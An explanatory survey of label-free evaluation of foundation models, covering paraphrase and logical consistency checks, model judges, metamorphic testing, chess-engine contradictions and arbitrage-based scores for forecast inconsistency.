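# Evaluating foundation models without labels: consistency, generalisation and instruction adherence

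## What can be measured without an answer key?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Evaluators usually measure how good such a model is at a task with an accuracy benchmark. They collect test items and give each one a label, which is the answer that counts as correct (the full set of labels is the answer key, or ground truth). They then run the model and report the share of outputs that match the labels. For items x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the accuracy of a model f is the number of items where f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, divided by n.

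The label, y, is the expensive part of that formula. Label-free evaluation tries to assess a model from its outputs without correct answers to compare them with. How well this can work depends partly on why the labels are missing.

### Why labels go missing

Answer keys are often missing because labelling is expensive. An oncologist's labelling time can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours, according to *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking model-written grades against a small set of human ones. At that rate, a modest test of 200 items that take two hours each would cost $200,000 with just one oncologist labelling each item.

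One opinion may not be enough, because experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that in HealthBench, a large test of medical answers, physicians split on 22.5% of cases over whether a response was good enough, and agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. Adding a third physician produces a majority, but the majority vote hides the split. In software engineering, researchers commonly pool several human ratings into one label. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this pooling can change how an automated grader is judged. They prefer to sort items by how much the humans agreed and to compare the grader with a held-out human within each group.

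Sometimes there is no label yet because the outcome lies in the future. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model's probability that Argentina would win the 2026 World Cup, which was then three years away. Other outcomes can never be observed. If a court jails a defendant because a model predicts another crime, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have committed it while free.

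Some tasks exceed human ability. *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" as an example of a question that no expert could label. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions that were old, popular and well defined from about three million unanswered posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

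A proposed solution can sometimes be checked conclusively even when no answer is known in advance. Each open problem in *FrontierMath*, a collection from the AI research group Epoch AI, comes with a program that tests proposed solutions, although nobody knew a solution when the group chose the problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with solutions checked in Lean, a programming language for proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two in the first benchmark run, and four other models solved none. Such checks can still miss correct solutions. Epoch AI withdrew two problems from the first collection after finding that their checkers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and a model that finds a proof of an Erdős problem but cannot translate it into Lean within the budget scores zero. Such checkers are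 rare outside mathematics and code, and most label-free evaluation deals with tasks that have neither an answer key nor a checker.

### Three criteria and a judge

In place of accuracy, evaluators can measure consistency, the fit between a model's answers to related inputs. Its simplest forms are paraphrase consistency, where the answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and self-consistency, where the answer stays the same when the question is repeated. Evaluators can also assess generalisation, which is whether a model still performs well on data unlike the data its developers trained or tuned it on. Without labels they cannot observe accuracy on the new data, so they estimate it from other signals. Yuan and colleagues list several, including the model's confidence and the disagreement between models. A third property is instruction adherence, the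 degree to which an output follows the prompt's instructions. Some instructions are verifiable constraints, such as a word limit, which a program can check by counting.

Many instructions, such as "be tactful", are not of that kind, so evaluators turn to a model judge, a language model that scores or compares models' outputs. A judge can grade adherence, or grade quality directly, so it is an instrument rather than a fourth criterion.

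| Measure | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers to repeated, reworded or logically related questions | The questions really are related as claimed, and wrong answers tend to vary |
| Generalisation | Behaviour on unfamiliar data with behaviour on familiar data | Signals that track accuracy on familiar data keep doing so elsewhere |
| Instruction adherence | An output with the demands in the prompt | Meeting the demands goes with being right or useful |
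| Model judge | An output with the judge's standard, or with a rival output | The judge can recognise errors that the other model makes |

Every entry in the last column can fail. A summary may keep to its word limit and be false from start to finish.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty decades before language models existed. A "test oracle" is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction without one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Checking a language model's answer to an unsolved question poses much the same problem.

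An early remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by a different team. The tester runs both versions on the same input and looks for differences. With several versions, a vote can decide which output to use. Comparing the answers of several language models builds on this idea and has the same weakness, since programs or models that share an error will agree.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a method that needs only one version of a program. It checks relations between the program's outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the two distances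 differ, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can also pick a stop v on the returned route and run the program from x to v and from v to y. Those two distances must add up to the distance from x to y.

Another of their examples shows that such a relation can reveal a fault that an answer key misses. A faulty program solves three linear equations and returns (0, 0, ⅓), which is correct, so the program would pass a test with an answer key. The tester then swaps the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, but the program now reports that there is none. The fault is in the step that chooses which equation to work from next, and the first ordering did not trigger it.

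Fluri and colleagues describe their checks on AI models, including chess engines stronger than any human, as a form of metamorphic testing. They state the general rule that whenever inputs satisfy a relation P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. For a paraphrase test, P is "these two questions mean the same" and Q is "the answers are equal".

### Contradiction and agreement

True answers satisfy Q, so if a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is false, though the violation does not show which. This assumes that P held. If a rewording changes the meaning, two different answers may both be right, and the mistake is the tester's. If the answers satisfy Q, they may still be false. For example, Barr and colleagues give the relation eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 as a test for a program that computes the exponential function. A program that returns 1 for every input passes this test but is right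 only at zero.

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a test has four options per question, each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, and a model always answers "B". Its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded or repeated, so it is 100% consistent, but it is only 25% accurate, no better than guessing. Suppose a second model is right 90% of the time, independently on each wording, with its errors spread evenly over the other three options. Its answers to two wordings of a question match with probability 0.9² + 3 × (0.1/3)², or about 81%. A ranking by consistency would put the first model ahead by almost 19 points.

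Inconsistency between a model's answers sets an upper limit on its accuracy. Suppose a model answers n questions in two wordings each, and let d be the share of questions on which its two answers differ. Each differing pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least dn of the 2n answers are wrong, and accuracy cannot exceed 1 − d/2. For the 90% model, d is about 19% and the limit is roughly 91%, very close to its true accuracy. For the model that always answers "B", d is zero and the limit is 100%. Setting a lower limit requires labels or an assumption about how the model errs.

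Shuffling the order of the options will expose a model that always answers "B", because the content of its answer changes with the order. It would not expose a model that has learned something false and picks the same wrong option wherever it appears. That model's mistake is a consistent error, a wrong answer that it repeats across samples or rewordings.

Agreement between different models is open to the same doubt. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models grade an investor pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China. All three gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections, but missed that a 2021 policy had banned the business. When the models had to write out relevant knowledge of the field before grading, Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed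 at 9.9. At least two of the three seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it at first.

### What a score is good for

Reliability is how stable a measurement is when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. A model that always answers "B" will score 100% for consistency every time it is tested. That score is perfectly reliable, but it has no validity as a measure of what the model knows.

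The distinction matters in practice for model judges because rerunning a judge is much easier than finding people to compare it with. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) distinguishes stability, measured by repeated agreement among a judge's own scores, from alignment with human judgement, measured by comparison with independent human ratings. (The title uses "reliability" to mean trustworthiness in the everyday sense, and usage in this literature is loose.) In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict on a retest but had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt. Repeating the test cannot reveal this kind of bias because it affects every run in the same way.

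A score can also be good enough to tell better models from worse ones without being good enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. Song and colleagues measured agreement between three judges at both the model and item levels, using writing tasks and 32 models. When they averaged each model's scores over 100 tasks, the judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On single outputs, the correlation between judges was 0.72. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and the models were also easy to tell apart, with mean scores from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10. Models closer in quality would presumably have been harder to rank. Both correlations compare the judges with one another rather than with correct answers.

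A leaderboard needs only model-level scores, but a patient deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs an item-level score, as does a developer who uses scores as rewards in training. Some methods provide only one of the two. Yuan and colleagues' technique ranks models by how often they agree with one another, and it gives a score for each model but not for individual answers. Conversely, a model's stated confidence might separate its own right answers from its wrong ones quite well, but the model with the higher average confidence is not necessarily more accurate.

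### No labels, or a few

Some methods use no labels at any stage. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) presents one for testing judges that give yes-or-no labels according to a rubric, and applies it to West Frisian, which has very little labelled data. For each item, the judge must produce a similar one. A verifier then randomly checks either that parts of the new item meet the same criteria as parts of the original, or that the whole new item gets the same result under the rubric. A judge that cannot determine the correct labels can prepare for one check but not both. De Wynter's proof gives such a judge a probability of (¼)ʳ of getting through r rounds undetected, or 1 in 64 for three rounds.

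Instead of using labels, the proof assumes that the true label follows from the rubric and some rule for combining its criteria. When users write their own rubric, the guarantee is relative to that rubric, and if the rubric is bad, a judge can get a perfect score for measuring the wrong thing. De Wynter also ran the method on labelled data to see whether its results tracked accuracy.

Other methods keep a small labelled set for calibration, to measure how far a label-free score is from the truth. Nie and colleagues needed one for their work on unsolved questions. They use language models to check each candidate answer for factual and logical errors, repeating the verdict and sometimes requiring a unanimous vote, to rule out false answers and leave the rest to human experts. To learn which screening procedure worked best, they needed questions with known answers, so they took 500 from Humanity's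 Last Exam, a very hard expert-written test, and another 30 from Stack Exchange. Their approach therefore still depends on an answer key for a different set of questions, and assumes that a screen that works on solved questions also works on unsolved ones.

UQ still offers little evidence that answers passing its automatic screen are correct. On the leaderboard in its *About Unsolved Questions*, OpenAI's o3 Pro has answers to 75 of 500 questions that passed the screen, and humans have confirmed four of them. GPT-5 has 88 that passed, with none confirmed. Volunteers need time to verify answers, so the confirmed counts are minimums, and an unconfirmed answer may well be right. For now, nobody can say whether GPT-5 comes first on the screen because it solved more questions or because its wrong answers are harder to spot.

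## How is consistency across paraphrases measured?

To measure paraphrase consistency, an evaluator rewords a question in several ways, checks that the meaning is unchanged, gives each rewording to the model and compares the answers. Every step involves a choice, and these choices affect the result so much that readers can rarely compare two published figures directly.

### Producing the paraphrases

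Researchers wrote the first large collection of paraphrases mostly by hand, but language models now do most of the rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five versions of each question and told it to keep the meaning and avoid negations. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a hint with each request, such as to reorder the clauses or sound more formal, so that the versions would vary.

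Next, Faghih and colleagues discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since a near-copy tests very little. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the two questions were interchangeable, and a smaller model to check that each implied the other. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a model to check whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. By that test, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days".

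The evaluator then gives the model every version, usually with random sampling off so that a change in the answer comes from the wording. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can also change the answer. Lunardi and colleagues kept the order fixed, while Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried each wording with eight orders.

### Deciding which answers match

When a multiple-choice question has four options, the evaluator compares the letters the model chose for each paraphrase. Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.25" and "1/4". For whole sentences, another language model often has to judge whether the answers match. Some questions also have several right answers. If a model is asked to name a country that borders Greece, it can answer Albania once and Bulgaria the next time without contradicting itself. *Measuring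 and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) therefore leaves such questions out of its consistency score.

Several recent studies instead grade each answer against a key and compare the grades. Faghih and colleagues use three grades for factual questions: correct, incorrect and not attempted. This method requires labels, and it measures something slightly different, because two different wrong answers get the same grade and count as agreement. For mathematics questions, they also treated each wrong number as a separate answer and found variation that the grades did not show.

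### Turning the answers into a score

Suppose a model answers A, A, A, C to four paraphrases of a four-option question. Let pⱼ be the share of paraphrases that get answer j, so that A has a share of 0.75 and C has 0.25. Common scores for this one set of answers range from 0 to 0.75:

| Score | How to compute it | Value for A, A, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 if all the answers match, otherwise 0 | 0 |
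| Pairwise agreement | Matching pairs divided by all n(n − 1)/2 pairs | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 1 − (−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 4 | 0.59 |
| Majority share | The largest pⱼ | 0.75 |

The stray C is one answer in four, so it costs the majority share a quarter. But it disagrees with each of the other three answers, so it spoils three of the six pairs. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. It is zero when they all match and log 4 when they divide evenly among four options. Here it is 0.562 in natural logarithms, and dividing by log 4, or 1.386, gives 0.41. (Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases instead, which in this example is also log 4.)

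The majority share does not measure how the other answers are distributed. It is 0.5 for both A, A, C, C and A, A, B, C, although the second set is more scattered. Pairwise agreement falls from 2/6 for the first set to 1/6 for the second, and the entropy score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The majority share cannot fall below 0.25 with four options or 0.5 with two. A model that guesses at random on four paraphrases has an average majority share of 0.53 with four options and 0.69 with two. Its pairwise agreement averages 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. The pairwise agreement of 0.5 in the example is therefore twice what guessing would give, but on yes-or-no questions it would be no better than guessing. An evaluator can correct for this by computing (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m), where s is the pairwise agreement and m is the number of options. The corrected score is 0.33 in the example and zero in the yes-or-no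 case. The correction assumes that a guessing model spreads its guesses evenly across the options, so it does not lower the score of a model that always answers "B".

Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of paraphrases grows. Suppose a model answers A with 90% probability on each wording, independently, and C otherwise. Its answers will be unanimous on 82% of questions with two wordings, 53% with six and 39% with nine. Its pairwise agreement averages 82% regardless of the number of wordings, so it is the safer score for comparing studies.

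### Two early tests

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace. The model fills in the blank in paraphrases such as "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___", and the consistency score is the share of pattern pairs that get the same answer. BERT-large, a leading language model of the time, was 61% consistent and 48% accurate. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23% accurate, so a model can get a perfect consistency score by repeating one answer whatever the subject.

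Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proposed a more general method that needs no curated questions. The evaluator takes any body of text, edits each passage in a known way and scores how much the model's output changes. Whether the output should change depends on the edit. Their test of knowledge inserts "not" into sentences from Wikipedia and measures how much the perplexity rises. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. A model that has learned that April is the fourth month should assign a much lower probability to the negated sentence than to the original.

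Across models of many sizes, this score closely tracked accuracy on TriviaQA, a labelled set of quiz questions. The method assumes that most of the sentences are true, so Wikipedia effectively replaces the answer key. The method could also help detect models that ignore much of the wording. For example, Cohere's command model answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not.

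### How often rewording changes the answer

In September 2025 Lunardi and colleagues published a test of 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with four options per question. Each question had six wordings, counting the original. On average, a model gave the same answer to every wording for about 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three or four different answers for between 2% and 6%.

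The average probably overstates the models' consistency. Six of the 34 models have almost the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, close to chance, as would happen if each picked the same option number nearly every time. If those six were perfectly consistent, the other 28 averaged only about 64–82% consistency. Rewording also lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 between the original and reworded rankings on every benchmark.

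In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues reported tests of 13 models on four benchmarks with free-form answers. The highest rate of inconsistency came from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, whose answers received conflicting grades in 47% of paraphrase sets on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades in 15% of sets on GSM8K and 30% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These figures are not comparable with those of Lunardi and colleagues, because the two studies differ in the number of wordings, the type of answer and the definition of a match.

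Faghih and colleagues also compared the grade on the original wording with the commonest grade across all wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions, although accuracy usually moved by less than five points. The gains and losses largely cancelled. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote, yet its grade changed on 23% of the questions. (Some of these changes may be between a wrong answer and no answer.)

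A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reworded 262 prompts that make a model choose what to attend to first, for example a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living subject first. This is good evidence that the overall rate does not depend on the particular wordings, but individual choices could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

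Thakur and colleagues measured how often models solved a problem in at least one wording and how often they solved it in every wording. They produced about 20 rewordings per problem and tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93% on the original GSM8K problems. It solved 99% in at least one wording, but only 38% in every wording. A score this low doesn't require frequent errors, because a model that was right 95% of the time on each of 20 wordings, independently, would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The paper also reports that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. Much of this difference is expected, because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points.

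Choi's score, XParaCon, measures how much accuracy varies between three wordings of each question, the original and two paraphrases:

XParaCon = −log₂( (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) / n )

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's three accuracies on question i. Each accuracy is the share of the eight option orders on which the model chose correctly. A score one point higher means half the average deviation. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, an average deviation of 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, or 9 points.

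These levels of inconsistency are not typical, because Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly under all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. This selection makes Llama's own score low by construction. XParaCon needs an answer key but does not reward correct answers, and a model that got every question wrong would have an infinite score. On the mathematics questions, Mistral-7B was 34% accurate and scored 2.73, higher than Llama-3.1-8B, which was 74% accurate and scored 1.92.

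There is less evidence on newer models, and the strongest one named in these tests, GPT-5, is now over a year old. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They used it to reword factual questions that the tested model had answered correctly in the original wording. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, GPT-5 failed on 10% of these questions after one rewording, and failed at least once on 26% of them across five rewordings. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B, the model used in training the paraphraser, were 40% and 87%. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that larger Qwen 3 models were more stable than smaller ones, and that step-by-step reasoning helped. The best models of late 2026 are therefore probably more consistent than GPT-5, but these studies don't show by how much.

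### Has the meaning changed?

The main objection to all these results is that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning of the original, and how often they do depends heavily on which model writes them. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) manually checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's kept the meaning, compared with 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's.

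Some paraphrases change the meaning subtly. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, according to a model judge that matched the human consensus better than the average annotator did. Changing "may cause" to "causes" would not affect most quiz questions, but it could change the answer to a question about what a study had shown.

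Using a model to check the paraphrases helps, but the checker makes mistakes too. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that model judges often accept rewrites so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. A strict checker can also lead evaluators to choose paraphrases that hardly differ from the original. When Yu and colleagues compared paraphrasing models, Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 99% of the time but tended to produce near-copies, while Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording much more but kept the meaning only 65% of the time.

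Faghih and colleagues answer the objection most thoroughly. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, with GSM8K the lowest. Each question has about eight paraphrases, so if the 7.6% of GSM8K pairs on which people and the filter disagreed were all faulty paraphrases, scattered at random, nearly half of the GSM8K sets would contain at least one. That is more than enough to account for GPT-4.1's conflicts in 15% of sets.

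They therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis with only those paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human judges to about 98%. The share of questions whose usual grade differed from the original fell from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. They conclude that their findings do not depend on loose filtering. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared.

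The other studies are more vulnerable to faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks for future work. Stability fell steadily as they added paraphrases, which they take as a sign that the paraphrases were sound. But adding a wording can never make a set of answers more unanimous, and faulty paraphrases would also lower stability. Yu and colleagues used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3, to train their paraphraser and to validate its output. This rewards any change of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 misses, and they acknowledge that judge errors may affect their results.

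Thakur and colleagues did not compare their validation with human judgement. When they replaced both the validator and the judge with another model, the average share of problems on which rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 46% to 36%, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed. Their opening example is a GSM8K problem about the thickness of four books, which Phi-4 failed after a rewording turned it into a series of questions. The paper prints only an abridged version, which shows none of the measurements. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4 was right to reply that it had insufficient information.

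### Changing the context instead of the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, try to avoid the problem by leaving the question alone. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, a sum about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace follows the remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They call the resulting measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3. The evaluator samples 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, then computes

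C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

where P and P′ are the two distributions of answers and D is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The added sentence must not give away the answer or mislead the model. On a set of statistics questions, the sentences neither helped nor hurt on average across 26 models, though Wu and colleagues note that this does not prove that every sentence is neutral. A separate model placed about 96% of the sentences in the intended subject area.

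They then tested how well C3 separates right answers from wrong ones, using 16 models and six benchmarks. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, C3 reached 0.92, compared with 0.84 for paraphrase consistency and 0.86 for repeating the question. On SimpleQA, the figures were 0.82, 0.77 and 0.79. Paraphrase consistency did slightly worse than repetition on all six benchmarks, as would be expected if some paraphrases had changed the question.

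C3 has its own weakness, because it compares two distributions but doesn't measure how spread out each one is. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and C, both with and without the extra sentence, gets a perfect C3 because the two distributions are identical, even though any two of its answers match only about half the time.

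## What do logical relations between questions reveal?

Rewording a question tests only one relation, that two questions with the same meaning should get the same answer. A model that says "yes" to everything passes this test, but it fails when the evaluator also asks the opposite questions, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Logic and probability provide many more relations to test.

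These consistency checks all fit the general rule of Fluri and colleagues that a relation P between questions implies a relation Q between their true answers. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament therefore had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gave 40%, anyone could tell before the tournament that at least one of the two probabilities was wrong.

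### Contradictions in chess

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Anyone can see whether it wins a game, but no human can say whether its evaluation of a single position is right. The engine scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. They used four checks:

| Check | What should leave the evaluation (almost) unchanged | Positions | Off by more than 0.05 | Off by more than 0.5 |
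|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | Playing the engine's own best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Giving each side the other's pieces and turn | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The first row looks worst partly because it records the largest gap across several versions of each position. Large failures were rare. In one, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended, because that move let White force checkmate.

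When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the biggest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many large failures, though fewer small ones. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

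Some of these contradictions probably reflect a short search. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) reproduced similar ones in Stockfish, another leading engine, at a search depth of only 10 half-moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper, and that for each position the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

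Language models do much worse. Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after a half-turn of the board. Even the best model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal. Averaging only the pairs in which both positions received an ordinary score would leave one model with just 32 of the 500 pairs, so a model could look consistent by failing to answer. On four other kinds of change, such as swapping the colours, ranking the models by stability gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were in reverse order.

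### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, and paraphrases of a question should get equal probabilities. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so the forecast 100-metre world record should never rise from one year to the next. Finally, by Bayes' rule, the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A.

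GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on opposites, with strong violations in 11% of pairs compared with 53%. It barely improved on Bayes' rule, where the rate of strong violations fell from 69% to 59%. Random variation was not the main cause, since asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it. Prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together cut its failures on opposites to 3%, but its failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%.

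The legal tests work without agreement on the right verdict, because a worse record presumably shouldn't help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten altered versions of each, with more or fewer past crimes or a more or less serious charge. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an altered version with a worse record.

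They also tested a small model trained to detect human rights violations in court cases. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its decision, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" decisions. Here too, a targeted search found far more inconsistencies than a random one.

### The price of a contradiction

These forecasting results are hard to compare because each check has its own formula. The Bayes score, for example, takes a square root, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the gap for a pair of opposites must reach 0.2. This accounts for at least some of GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule.

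*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring inconsistency in a common unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. If those were the prices of two tickets, each paying $1 if its outcome occurred, a trader could sell both for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, making a guaranteed profit of $0.10.

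At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if it comes true, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can be sure of under every possible outcome. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, it works out as

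V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) = −2 ln(0.9949), or about 0.01. The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to one. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first ticket and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Either way, the trader keeps about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count anything at or above that level as a failure.

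The score also penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of one by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their score is higher, at 0.057. Saying 1% when the other forecast implies 11% is a much bigger mistake than saying 60% when it implies 50%.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues needed questions whose answers had become known. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

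Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The table lists the ten checks and, for each one, the correlation across forecasters between its inconsistency score and the Brier score. F is the model's forecast. A high positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

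| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
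| And–or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(A) is the average of F(A given B) and F(A given not B), weighted by F(B) and 1 − F(B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

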